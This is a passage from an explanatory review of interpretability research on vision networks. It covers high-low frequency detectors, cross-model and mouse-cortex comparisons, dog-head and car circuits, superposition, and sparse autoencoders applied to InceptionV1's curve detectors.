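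Each neuron responded to artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, but only within a limited range of angles. Together, the family covered the full circle. Feature visualizations still showed a contrast between fine and smooth when the researchers penalized similarity between the images, which made them reasonably confident that nothing else triggers the neurons. However, they report no hand-labelled photographs like those Cammarata used for curves, so it is unclear how much of the neurons' weaker activity comes from frequency contrasts.

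### Two possible circuits

Schubert and colleagues considered two possible sources of these neurons' preference for a direction. The layer before, conv2d2, might already contain neurons that respond to a change from fine to smooth in a particular direction, and mixed3a might refine their signals or simply pass them on. The curve neurons of mixed3b work roughly like this. Alternatively, conv2d2 might only have neurons for fine texture and neurons for smooth areas, with no preferred direction. The direction would then come from the positions of the positive and negative weights, as it does for the neurons that compare a coloured area with a black-and-white one.

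Both circuits could give the same activation for every image, so testing the responses of the mixed3a neurons can't distinguish them. Their weights would differ, however. The following grids, with invented numbers, are for a neuron that prefers fine texture on the left and a smooth area on the right:

```
from an input that         from a fine-texture     from a smoothness
already has a direction    detector                detector
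   0   1   0                  1   0  -1              -1   0   1
   0   2   0                  2   0  -2              -2   0   2
   0   1   0                  1   0  -1              -1   0   1
```

If the input neuron already detects the change, its weights should be positive along the line where the change occurs, as in the left grid. The other two grids belong together and create the direction themselves. Suppose that the fine-texture and smoothness detectors each have an activation of 1 wherever their kind of texture is present, and that the bias is −2:

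| Image | From fine-texture detector | From smoothness detector | Sum with bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, smooth right | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Fine everywhere | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Smooth everywhere | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Smooth left, fine right | −4 | −4 | −10 | 0 |
| Fine above, smooth below | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Rotating both grids a quarter turn clockwise would produce a neuron that responds to the last image instead.

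The trained network matches this second design. Most of the conv2d2 neurons with large weights to mixed3a:110 either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. The other detectors have the same arrangement at different angles. Schubert and colleagues were surprised that the same two groups of conv2d2 neurons provide input to the entire family. One group seems to respond to fine textures in general, and the other to coarse ones.

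### Checking the two groups

To check that the groups were real, the researchers factorized the weights with NMF, which gave a high-frequency factor and a low-frequency factor. No single conv2d2 neuron dominates either factor. The five largest entries shown range from 0.93 down to 0.55 for the high-frequency factor and from 0.44 down to 0.34 for the low-frequency factor.

The researchers then measured how the factors respond to images that each contain a single frequency, rotated to many angles. The high-frequency factor responded to fine patterns and the low-frequency factor to coarse ones, mostly regardless of angle. The second design requires inputs like these, without a preferred direction. The positions of the weights also match that design, since the two factors have almost exactly opposite patterns, with one exciting a detector where the other inhibits it.

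InceptionV1's architecture may make the result look neater. The connections from conv2d2 to mixed3a pass through a bottleneck, which is structured much like a factorization. But Schubert and colleagues found similar factors in networks without this bottleneck, so the bottleneck can't be the whole explanation.

They also describe a neuron, conv2d2:181, that doesn't fit neatly into either factor. It detects contrasts in texture and already seems to have a spatial structure, but the network appears to use it because it responds to fine texture, and to make little use of that structure. If mixed3a got its sensitivity to direction from neurons like this one, as their responses alone might reasonably suggest, the weights from conv2d2:181 to the detector mixed3a:70 should form a solid positive stripe down the middle. Instead, they resemble those of an ordinary fine-texture neuron, perhaps with a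 slight positive bias overall.

The inputs may also explain why bright greens and magentas appear only on the fine-textured side of the feature visualizations. The high-frequency factor responds slightly to these colours.

This is good evidence for how the detectors get their direction, but Schubert and colleagues do not report editing the weights or rebuilding the detectors by hand. Their account predicts that swapping a detector's two grids should reverse the side on which it prefers fine texture.

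### What later neurons do with the signal

Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the overall size of their weights from the fifteen detectors. Eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries. The researchers call this by far the detectors' main contribution to the next layer, although most of the top 20 do something else. Other neurons that receive strong input include mixed3b:276, which compares the texture in the centre of a region with the texture around it, and mixed3b:365, which responds to an hourglass shape.

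The weights also show why the boundary neurons respond to a change in detail in either direction. For any boundary angle, their weights from fine-to-smooth and smooth-to-fine detectors are similar.

High-low frequency detectors at some angles have negative weights to mixed3b:314, a neuron that detects double boundaries. A change in texture in those directions therefore inhibits the neuron, which in effect requires the surface to continue there without a break.

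### Looking for the same features in other networks

A detailed account of these detectors would be of limited use if only InceptionV1 had them. In the informal essay *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) argues that each universal feature discovered gives researchers a "stable foothold" in future models. "Zoom In" had presented universality as a hypothesis with only anecdotal support and set a demanding standard for establishing it.

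Two networks can have similar activations without sharing a feature, because different features can occur in the same photographs. For example, a detector of fur texture in one network and a detector of dogs' bodies in another could be highly correlated. Olah and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to characterise several features carefully, show that the same features form in many models, and then find the same weight structure between those features in each model.

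*High-Low Frequency Detectors* goes some way towards this. The researchers found individual neurons of this kind in three more networks, at similar relative depths (the layer's number divided by the total number of layers):

| Network | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | about 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | about 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | about 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | about 29% |

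Each network has its own family of detectors covering all directions, though the exact angles vary. The agreement in depth is rough for AlexNet, which has so few layers that moving one layer up or down would change the relative depth by more than ten percentage points. In a version of AlexNet trained on places instead of ImageNet, the researchers found only some candidate detectors, for three directions.

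The weights are stronger evidence of similarity than the responses, because two networks could easily detect the same contrast by different means. In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, the two main factors behind the detectors were again one for high frequency and one for low, with nearly opposite spatial patterns. So the networks share a circuit as well as a response, at least across one pair of layers.

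"Zoom In" shows curve detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. In a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that curve detectors existed in every vision model the team had looked at. But the team chose which models to examine and judged the matches largely from feature visualizations, and the networks were all convolutional and trained on photographs. These comparisons provide good evidence that a few early features recur in such networks, but little evidence of how many do.

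### Shared and unshared dimensions in 162 models

A much larger comparison found mixed results near the output end of the network. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. They gave each model 22,248 photographs of objects and recorded the activations just before its output layer. They used these activations to calculate how similarly the model represents each pair of photographs, then summarised the similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension has a number for every photograph, which measures how strongly the dimension applies to it. One dimension might group animals together, and another red objects.

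The researchers paired up the dimensions of every two models and scored each dimension by how well it matched its partners:

```
universality = average over the 161 other models of
               cos²( dimension, its partner in that model )
```

The squared cosine is 1 if two dimensions weight the photographs identically. Once corrected for chance matches, a score near 0 means the dimensions agree no more than they would by luck.

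Scores for the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model agreed only to about 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached 64% of what was realistically possible. In 80% of the models, at least one dimension scored in the top quarter and at least one in the bottom quarter. Untrained networks scored near zero, which suggests that training produces the agreement.

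People then looked at the photographs that scored highest on 1,059 of the dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. In about 80% of the most universal dimensions, the photographs shared a kind of object or concept. Mahner and colleagues found that differences in architecture, training data, training objective, size and accuracy did not explain which dimensions became universal.

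This supports the idea that understandable features tend to recur across models, but it also gives a reason to doubt that a catalogue of universal features would completely describe any one model. The model-specific dimensions accounted for as much of a model's similarity structure as the universal ones did, and people could not interpret most of them. Some may be artefacts of compressing each model into 50 dimensions, or mixtures of features that would make sense separately.

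The study can't answer the question for curve or high-low frequency detectors, because its dimensions describe whole photographs rather than neurons and its main results come from late layers. Mahner and colleagues chose this approach partly because individual neurons have no obvious counterparts in other models. They also repeated the analysis at three earlier depths, where the more universal dimensions were again easier to interpret.

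### Two-part neurons in the mouse

"Zoom In" had suggested a more ambitious test. If researchers could use artificial networks to predict a feature that biologists then discovered in brains, this would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had told Olah and colleagues that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported neurons with a related preference. They studied the primary visual cortex, where the cortex begins to process signals from the eyes. Their experiments had four steps:

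1. Show 5,100 ImageNet photographs to an awake mouse and record the activity of thousands of neurons.
2. Overnight, train a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image.
3. Use this network to generate the image that should excite a neuron most, along with 20 other images that differ as much as possible but should still produce at least 85% of that response.
4. Show the generated images to the same mouse and record the same neurons again.

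The 20 varied images serve the same purpose as the diversity penalty in feature visualization, but the researchers could test the results on real neurons. On new photographs, the predictions had a median correlation of 0.71 with the recorded responses, after allowing for noise. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the best image, fairly close to the predicted 85%.

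For many neurons, one part of the varied images always contained the same pattern in the same place, while the other contained a texture that could shift without weakening the response much. To test this description, Ding and colleagues built new images from one fixed part and one part filled with randomly shifted texture. These produced 86% of the response to the varied images. Images made entirely of shifted texture produced only 31%, so the fixed part is necessary for a strong response.

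The two parts also tend to differ in spatial frequency. In about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the shifting part had finer detail than the fixed part. The researchers then took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled the birds and backgrounds with stripes. According to the predictive network, 99.1% of the neurons preferred an image containing a boundary to one with uniform stripes. The stripes on either side of the preferred boundary differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in angle for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%.

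The researchers did not show the stripes to mice, so the results for these images are the network's predictions. The predicted effect of frequency in natural images was also weak, with median correlations of −0.14 for the fixed part and 0.09 for the shifting part. The evidence that the neurons have two parts is therefore stronger than the evidence that they detect boundaries.

### How close is the match?

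Neuroscientists had long known of cells that respond to edges where brightness changes. Andreas Tolias, one of the study's senior researchers, explained in a press release from the University of Göttingen that the two-part neurons respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency instead, which could help to separate an object from its background. High-low frequency detectors seem to do the same job in InceptionV1, and Ding and colleagues write that the two closely parallel each other. But there are substantial differences:

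| | InceptionV1 | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| How common | 15 of the 256 neurons in mixed3a | A tendency in most of the neurons sampled |
| Fine-textured side | Fine texture in general | A preferred texture, which can shift |
| Smoother side | Smooth areas in general | A particular pattern in a fixed place |
| Known inputs | Detectors of high and low frequency | Not identified |

The mouse neurons' preferences are quite specific. The response fell to 55% when the researchers replaced the fixed part with random pieces of photographs, and to 74% when they used another neuron's preferred texture in the shifting part. By contrast, Schubert and colleagues describe the inputs to the InceptionV1 detectors as responding to high or low frequency in general.

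Ding and colleagues were not looking for high-low frequency detectors and did not assume in their method that frequency would matter, so they are unlikely to have found the resemblance simply because they wanted to. But nobody had specified in advance how similar the cells had to be to count as a match. The claim was also worded more cautiously over time. The abstract of an earlier version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), suggested that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The published abstract omits this, and the discussion says only that the feature may be common to both.

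Mice and networks could respond identically and still use different circuits. Ding and colleagues examined some of the mouse wiring, using a dataset that combines recordings from neurons with a microscopic map of their connections. In 706 connected pairs, the receiving neuron usually tolerated more variation in its preferred images than the sending neuron did. The average increase was 0.16 on their scale, compared with 0.14 for pairs whose fibres ran close together without connecting. This small difference suggests that tolerance builds up from neuron to neuron. The result doesn't show whether separate cells for fine and coarse patterns feed the two parts of a neuron, as they do in InceptionV1.

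## Circuits for dog heads and cars in the deeper layers

The curve and high-low frequency circuits lie in the first five layers of InceptionV1, where features are still fairly simple. In "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues also described two circuits from deeper layers, whose neurons respond to whole objects or large parts of them. One detects dog heads and is about as orderly as the curve circuit. The other starts with a clean car detector, but the next layer mixes the car signal into neurons for dogs, which makes the weights much harder to interpret.

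### Separate paths for left-facing and right-facing heads

A photograph of a beagle should get the same label whichever way the dog is facing. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has two mirrored sets of neurons, one for dog heads facing left and one for those facing right, and the two sets inhibit each other at each step. Neurons at the end of the circuit then take positive input from both sets, so they respond to a head facing either way. The same "union over cases" occurs in conv2d1, where complex Gabor neurons respond to an edge whichever side is brighter.

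The positions of the weights fit this account. Some neurons in the two paths detect a head together with a neck, but only when the head is on the correct side. In the final step, the positive weights extend from the centre in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so the snouts end up at the same point.

The network could have used a cheaper design. A neuron that looked for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement would also respond to dogs facing either way, without needing two paths. The following simplified example, with invented numbers, shows what the extra neurons achieve. Let l measure how well the positions of the parts fit a left-facing head, and r how well they fit a right-facing one:

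```
left   = ReLU( l − r )
right  = ReLU( r − l )
head   = left + right
jumble = l + r
```

| Image | l | r | Left | Right | Head | Jumble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Head facing right | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Scrambled parts of a head | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Unlike the jumble detector, the circuit with two paths can distinguish a head from its scrambled parts, because parts that fit both directions equally well cancel out. Olah and colleagues compare this to a logical XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. A dog looking straight at the camera might also fit both directions equally, in which case this simplified circuit would miss it. In the real network, some parts of heads also influence the later head detectors directly, without going through either path.

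Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced such a sophisticated solution. A classifier can do well without one, as Brendel and Bethge showed with a network that ignores how image patches are arranged. The dog-head circuit is therefore evidence that InceptionV1 represents the arrangement of a head, but not that its accuracy depends heavily on doing so.

### Removing the right-facing detector

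Deeper features are harder to test with artificial images. A few lines of code can draw a curve at any angle, but testing a dog-head detector the same way would require something like a 3D model of a dog. Olah and colleagues expected reading and editing weights to remain comparatively easy.

In the CVPR slides, Olah presents such an edit as one answer to how researchers can know they aren't fooling themselves. Removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This is expected if the circuit works as described, but not if it is a jumble detector. The result also suggests that the direct routes can't fully replace the missing path, at least for some images.

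However, the slides report the result in one sentence. They don't identify the neuron, explain how Olah removed it, or give the number of animals the network misclassified. They also don't include results for left-facing animals or for removing a different neuron from the same layer, so a reader can't tell whether the damage was specific to right-facing animals. Bau and colleagues' experiment on ski resorts included such controls.

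Mirrored photographs would be a simple control, because the two versions show the same animal and differ only in direction. If the account is right, removing the right-facing detector should harm recognition of the right-facing version much more than the left-facing one.

Even that would not test the inhibition between the paths. To test it, researchers could set the negative weights between the paths to zero and leave everything else unchanged. In the simplified example, the circuit would then respond to scrambled parts as strongly as a jumble detector does. Olah and colleagues planned to analyse the circuit in a later article and test their theory by editing weights.

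### A car detector mixed into dog neurons

The car circuit begins with a neuron in mixed4c that detects windows at the top of its filter and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, mixed4d, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs, rather than building a more refined car neuron.

The network had already separated cars from everything else in mixed4c before combining them with dogs, so difficulty telling the two apart doesn't explain the mixed responses. Olah and colleagues therefore suggested that the mixing is "in some sense, deliberate". They called it superposition and proposed that it saves neurons, because a layer can store a car feature without dedicating a neuron to it if later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs.

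A small example shows how this can work. Suppose that two neurons, a and b, each detect a different kind of dog and also respond to cars:

```
a = dog1 + car
b = dog2 + car
car detector in a later layer = ReLU( a + b − 1 )
```

| Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Car | a | b | Later car detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (wrong) |

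A car activates both neurons, while either dog alone activates only one, and the bias of −1 removes that weaker signal. So the layer can store three features in two neurons. This fails when both dogs appear together, because a and b then have the same activations as for a car. No later neuron could distinguish the two cases, however complicated its computation.

Such failures are rare if the features are rare. If two dog features each appear independently in 1% of images, both appear in only one image in 10,000. The best dog features to combine with cars would be ones that seldom occur together, such as those of two different breeds.

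Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, calculate the benefit for an even simpler case. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number:

```
h = f₁ − f₂
estimate of f₁ = ReLU( h )
estimate of f₂ = ReLU( −h )
```

The estimates are wrong only when both features are present, because h is then 0. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing 0 for the other gives an error of p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and when p is 1%, it reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. Without the ReLU, even the best linear estimate explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

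A layer with many neurons has much more room for sharing. In a space with n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n. The main limit is how many features are active at once. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of neurons needed to read every possible combination with one fixed linear map grows almost as fast as the square of the number of active features.

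Olah and colleagues trace how the car signal enters the dog neurons, but they don't show how later layers separate the two again or say how many neurons are involved. The circuit is good evidence that a network can mix a feature with others after isolating it, but weaker evidence that it does this to save neurons.

### One weight for 25 connections

The neuron mixed4e:55, in the layer after mixed4d, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its feature visualizations separately show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so these don't seem to share a subtle property.

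Suppose a later neuron for cats has a weight of +1 from mixed4e:55. This makes sense for cat faces and legs, but mixed4e:55 also responds to the fronts of cars, so a car would count as evidence for a cat. A negative weight from another neuron that responds to cars can correct this mistake. Someone who read only the first weight would then wrongly conclude that cars excite the cat neuron, because the second weight offsets that effect.

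The problem grows quickly when the receiving neuron is also polysemantic. If the two neurons each have five meanings, the network can't strengthen one of the 25 possible connections between meanings without changing the other 24. A path through three such neurons has 125 combinations of meanings but only two weights.

Researchers can still study circuits with polysemantic neurons by describing each thing that excites a neuron and reasoning, to some extent, about its connections. But they lose much of what made the curve circuit readable, where they could explain a positive weight in a particular place by the two neurons it connects.

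### Splitting neurons or preventing the mixture

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed two possible remedies for polysemantic neurons. Researchers could "unfold" a trained network into a larger one whose neurons each have one meaning, or train networks that don't develop polysemantic neurons.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, unfolded neurons in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. One of these, number 1660, responds to both digital clocks and cauliflower. Different neurons in the previous layer activate it in each case, so its incoming weights can be divided into those for clocks (A), those for cauliflower (B) and those that are not specific to either (S). Hesse and colleagues replaced the neuron with three others:

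```
clock neuron       = A + S
cauliflower neuron = B + S
shared neuron      = S
original neuron    = clock + cauliflower − shared = A + B + S
```

Here each letter stands for the input that arrives through those weights. The three neurons always add up to the original, so the network's output stays the same. Across all the neurons that Hesse and colleagues split, the neuron intended for the first concept had 114% of the original activation on images of that concept, while the neuron intended for the second had −9%. On images of the second concept, the neuron intended for it had 125% and the other had −21%. The method relies on class labels to find the concepts and handles only two at a time.

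A later method, *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), splits a neuron into subunits without using labels. It collects the image positions that most strongly activate the neuron and multiplies each input's activation by its weight, as in the attribution test on curve detectors. It then groups positions with similar contributions and divides the neuron's weights among the groups. For example, a neuron with inputs for whiskers, fur, headlights and grilles would become a cat subunit with the first two weights and a car subunit with the other two. If no group clearly dominates an input, the subunits share its weight equally.

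They applied this method to DINOv2, a vision transformer. The score for how similar a unit's top images are to each other rose from 36.2 to 64.9, higher than for any of the ten methods they compared it with, including several kinds of sparse autoencoder. Three AI judges ranked the method's units second. The network's accuracy stayed at 84.3%, as the design guarantees.

However, this solves only part of the problem for circuits. The method adds the subunits together again before the next layer, so the cat and car subunits still have the same outgoing weights. It also treats each neuron separately, which means many subunits across a layer may detect the same thing.

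Shi and colleagues also describe an experiment on the other remedy, training. Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into a larger number with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of nonzero weights constant. In networks trained on logical tasks, this reduced measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially when neurons had many features to represent. It also improved the accuracy of several image classifiers. Gao and colleagues' sparse language models use a similar idea.

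### Why neurons acquire several meanings

In the 2020 slides, Olah leaves open how widespread polysemantic neurons are and why they form. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, has since become the usual explanation for why they form. Shi and colleagues review small artificial networks trained to do this. Depending on how important and how rare a feature is, these networks give it its own dimension, make it share one, or drop it. Features that rarely occur together can share a dimension with little interference, as the car example suggests.

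In one mathematical model in the survey, sharing can be optimal only if a feature's kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare extreme values. A feature that is present in 1% of cases and absent otherwise has a kurtosis of about 98, while one that is present half the time has a kurtosis of 1. The threshold applies only to that model's training objective.

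Neurons can also become polysemantic when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. Suppose two neurons compute dog + car and dog − car, before any ReLU. Both respond to both features, but half their sum is exactly the dog signal and half their difference is exactly the car signal. The features don't interfere, so this isn't superposition. Random initial weights may also put two features in the same neuron, and some training methods then keep them together even if other neurons are free.

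Kong and colleagues found that adding neurons reduced the mixing, which supports the idea that a lack of room is one cause. But according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. The car circuit doesn't settle that question either, because Olah and colleagues don't show that mixed4d had run out of neurons.

### How common polysemantic neurons are

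Estimates depend on the layer, the network and the definition. Mu and Andreas's figure of 31% comes from a single late layer of one scene classifier. No comparable count exists for all of InceptionV1.

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to automate the judgement of how polysemantic each neuron in a ResNet-50 is. They took the 50 image patches that most activated each neuron and scored how clearly these fell into separate groups that matched different classes and descriptions. Neurons in the last stage of the network scored higher than those in the stage before, and most high-scoring neurons in the last stage had two or three groups.

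This fits the impression that deeper neurons are more often mixed, but the evidence is weak. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches instead of 50, the new ranking of neurons had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the old one. Their baseline for how well the patches separate into groups has a problem too. It rotates all the data points together, which leaves the distances between them unchanged, so it can't show what the score would be without groups.

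A larger comparison looked at how the number of clean neurons changes with a model's size. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, searched for "Rosetta neurons", which have closely matching activations in independently trained models. Their vision models had between about 40,000 and 600,000 neurons. The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as

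```
number of Rosetta neurons ∝ (total neurons)^α,   α between 0.5 and 0.7
```

A model with ten times as many neurons has only three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons falls to between a third and a half of their share in the smaller model.

To estimate how many neurons have a single meaning, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each sampled neuron and asked whether the images shared one coherent visual feature. As models grew, the share of neurons judged to have such a feature rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the rest. The test covers only the strongest activations, and other meanings may appear at weaker ones, so they treat the results as a guide to trends rather than an exact measure.

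They explain both trends with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. The feature ranked r has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. The most important features get nearly clean neurons, and the rest remain mixed. The number of clean features then grows as N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons, so an exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7. The model assumes that networks have more features than neurons, so its fit to the counts isn't independent evidence for superposition.

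## Replacing neurons as the unit of analysis

If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, a diagram of the weights between neurons will be hard to read however carefully researchers label it. Hesse, Bağcı and their colleagues responded by splitting single neurons into parts. More commonly, researchers look for new directions that each have one meaning. A few have instead tried to derive the units from the weights.

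### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If x is the list of a layer's activations at one image position, a sparse autoencoder approximates it as follows:

```
x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + fₘdₘ
fᵢ = ReLU( encoder weightsᵢ · x + encoder biasᵢ )
```

Here b is a fixed bias, each d is a direction, and each f is the strength of that feature at this position. There are usually several times as many directions as neurons, but most strengths should be zero at any one position. Training adjusts the directions and the encoder to reduce

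```
loss = ‖ x − reconstruction ‖²  +  λ × Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖
```

The first term measures how much of the activations the sum fails to reproduce. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its size.

Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reproduce all the activations by using one direction per neuron, and researchers would learn nothing from it. To see what the penalty changes, suppose one neuron fires for both left and right curves, a second fires only for left curves, and a third fires only for right curves. A left curve then gives activations of (1, 1, 0), and a right curve gives (1, 0, 1).

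| Directions | Strengths for a left curve | Error | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per neuron | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 |
| One per curve | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

Both sets of unit-length directions reproduce the activations exactly, but the set with one direction per curve has the lower penalty. Training therefore tends to split the neuron with two meanings into separate directions.

The penalty makes the estimated strengths less accurate. If a feature's true strength is a and its direction has length 1, the loss for a strength f is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 1, a strength of 3 shrinks to 2.5, and any feature weaker than 0.5 disappears. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths at each position. This avoids the shrinkage but still discards the weakest features. Weak activations made up a substantial part of the total activity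 of the curve neuron mixed3b:379, so discarding them could matter.

### The missing curve detectors

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers that Olah and colleagues had surveyed neuron by neuron:

| Layer | Neurons included | Directions per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | all | 2 |
| conv2d1 | all | 4 |
| conv2d2 | all | 4 |
| mixed3a | 3×3 branch | 8 |
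| mixed3b | 5×5 branch | 8 |

The mixed3b branch has 96 neurons, so eight directions per neuron gives 768 directions. Gorton sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with large activations because most of an image is background that barely activates the network. Gorton interpreted the resulting features using feature visualizations and photographs sampled from ten levels of activation. For curves, Gorton also repeated the earlier tests with drawn arcs.

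Some of the features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded most strongly at orientations that no curve neuron covered, filling several of the gaps that *Curve Detectors* had shown.

Gorton also examined mixed3b:359, one of the "double curve" neurons. It broke down mainly into a detector for each of the two curves and another double-curve detector. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. As λ increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while those of the two single-curve features grew.

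We would expect this pattern if the neuron mixes two separate features. But a larger penalty favours descriptions that incur less of it, regardless of how the network uses them, as the example with three neurons shows. The weights could give stronger evidence, for instance if some later neurons used the left curve but not the right one.

Gorton's other examples include conv2d1:44, which the original survey could not categorise. The autoencoder divided it into brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. The neuron mixed3b:376, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

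Gorton calls the study "a very early report" and suspects that the examples are representative, but did not test this systematically. Gorton also does not report how many features make sense, and traced no circuits between them. The study therefore shows that learned directions can reveal features that are hard to see in single neurons, but not that the weights between such directions are easier to interpret.

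Training on one branch at a time was also a limitation. Gorton had expected each feature to stay in the branch with the most suitable filter size. Autoencoders trained on the whole of mixed3b showed that many features are spread over several branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so the limitation affects them less than most. In mixed5b, near the end of the network, most features were spread more widely.

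The best evidence from a systematic comparison of features with neurons comes from vision transformers. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, raters judged 640 randomly chosen units per layer without knowing which were neurons and which autoencoder features. Both the researchers and the 16 outside participants found the features easier to interpret in every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features such as the narrow space between two objects. However, these ratings measure confidence, which Colin and colleagues found to be a poor guide to understanding.

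### Many curve detectors or one ring

Finding more curve detectors raises the question of how many there are. Orientation changes continuously, so a network could represent it as a position on a closed loop in activation space. A smooth shape like this is called a manifold. In the paper on group crosscoders, Gorton mentions evidence that InceptionV1's curve features form such a manifold.

In the simplest case, the loop is a circle and each curve detector responds to one arc of it:

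```
point for orientation θ:   ( cos θ, sin θ )
detector for angle θₖ:     ReLU( cos( θ − θₖ ) − threshold )
```

With a threshold of 0.9, each detector covers about 52 degrees, so seven cover the circle. With a threshold of 0.99, each covers about 16 degrees, so it takes 23. The number of detectors depends on the chosen threshold, but the underlying representation has two coordinates in both cases.

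*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle and found that adding directions kept lowering the loss slightly, as each came to cover a smaller arc. An autoencoder with a limited number of directions might therefore use them to divide a frequently occurring manifold more and more finely instead of finding rarer features.

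They worked out when this would happen by assuming that both the frequency of features and the loss follow power laws:

```
frequency of the i-th most common feature  ∝  i^−(1+α)
loss on a manifold with n directions       ∝  n^−β
```

If β is smaller than α, the number of distinct features an autoencoder finds grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is its number of directions. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an autoencoder with ten times as many directions would find only five times as many features. In a simulation where just one feature was a manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million directions found only 3 million features.

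These results assume that all points on the manifold are equally far from the centre. When the distance varied, as it would if some curves were fainter than others, the loss stopped improving after about two directions per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distances more realistic and the best argument against the problem. They also trained an autoencoder with 7,680 directions on mixed3b, and a meaningful share of these pointed almost the same way as another. They leave open whether the autoencoder had sliced up manifolds or just learned some directions twice.

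*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses blocks of directions as the unit, to suit manifolds. The method limits how many blocks can be active at once, instead of how many directions. The size of a block's contribution shows how strongly a concept is present, and the contribution's position within the block shows which version of the concept it is. The first test used artificial data made by adding up known shapes, such as circles and spheres. The blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary TopK autoencoder.

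The researchers, who included Nick Cammarata, then returned to the curves of InceptionV1. A single block responded to drawn curves at every orientation. They had given it 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs, and measured how its contribution changed as a curve turned through 360 degrees:

| Pattern | Share of the block's variance |
|---|---|
| Repeats once per full turn | 59% |
| Repeats twice | 18% |
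| Repeats three times | 12% |
| Repeats more often | 11% |

The pattern that repeats twice per full rotation is the same for a curve and its upside-down version. Fel and colleagues argue that neurons whose responses repeat every 180 degrees take their input from this part of the block. Any response to orientation can be written as a sum of such patterns, so the sum alone proves nothing, but they report that its concentration in the first three patterns is far from that of a random baseline.

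Fel and colleagues conclude that the large number of separate curve features is an artefact of the autoencoder, not a property of the network. This is convincing for the autoencoder's features, which change with its settings, but less so for the ten curve neurons. The network applies a ReLU to each of these neurons separately, so they are real steps in the computation. Fel and colleagues also don't trace the weights into or out of the block. The ring is a compact description of what mixed3b represents about curves, while *Curve Circuits* explains how earlier layers compute it.

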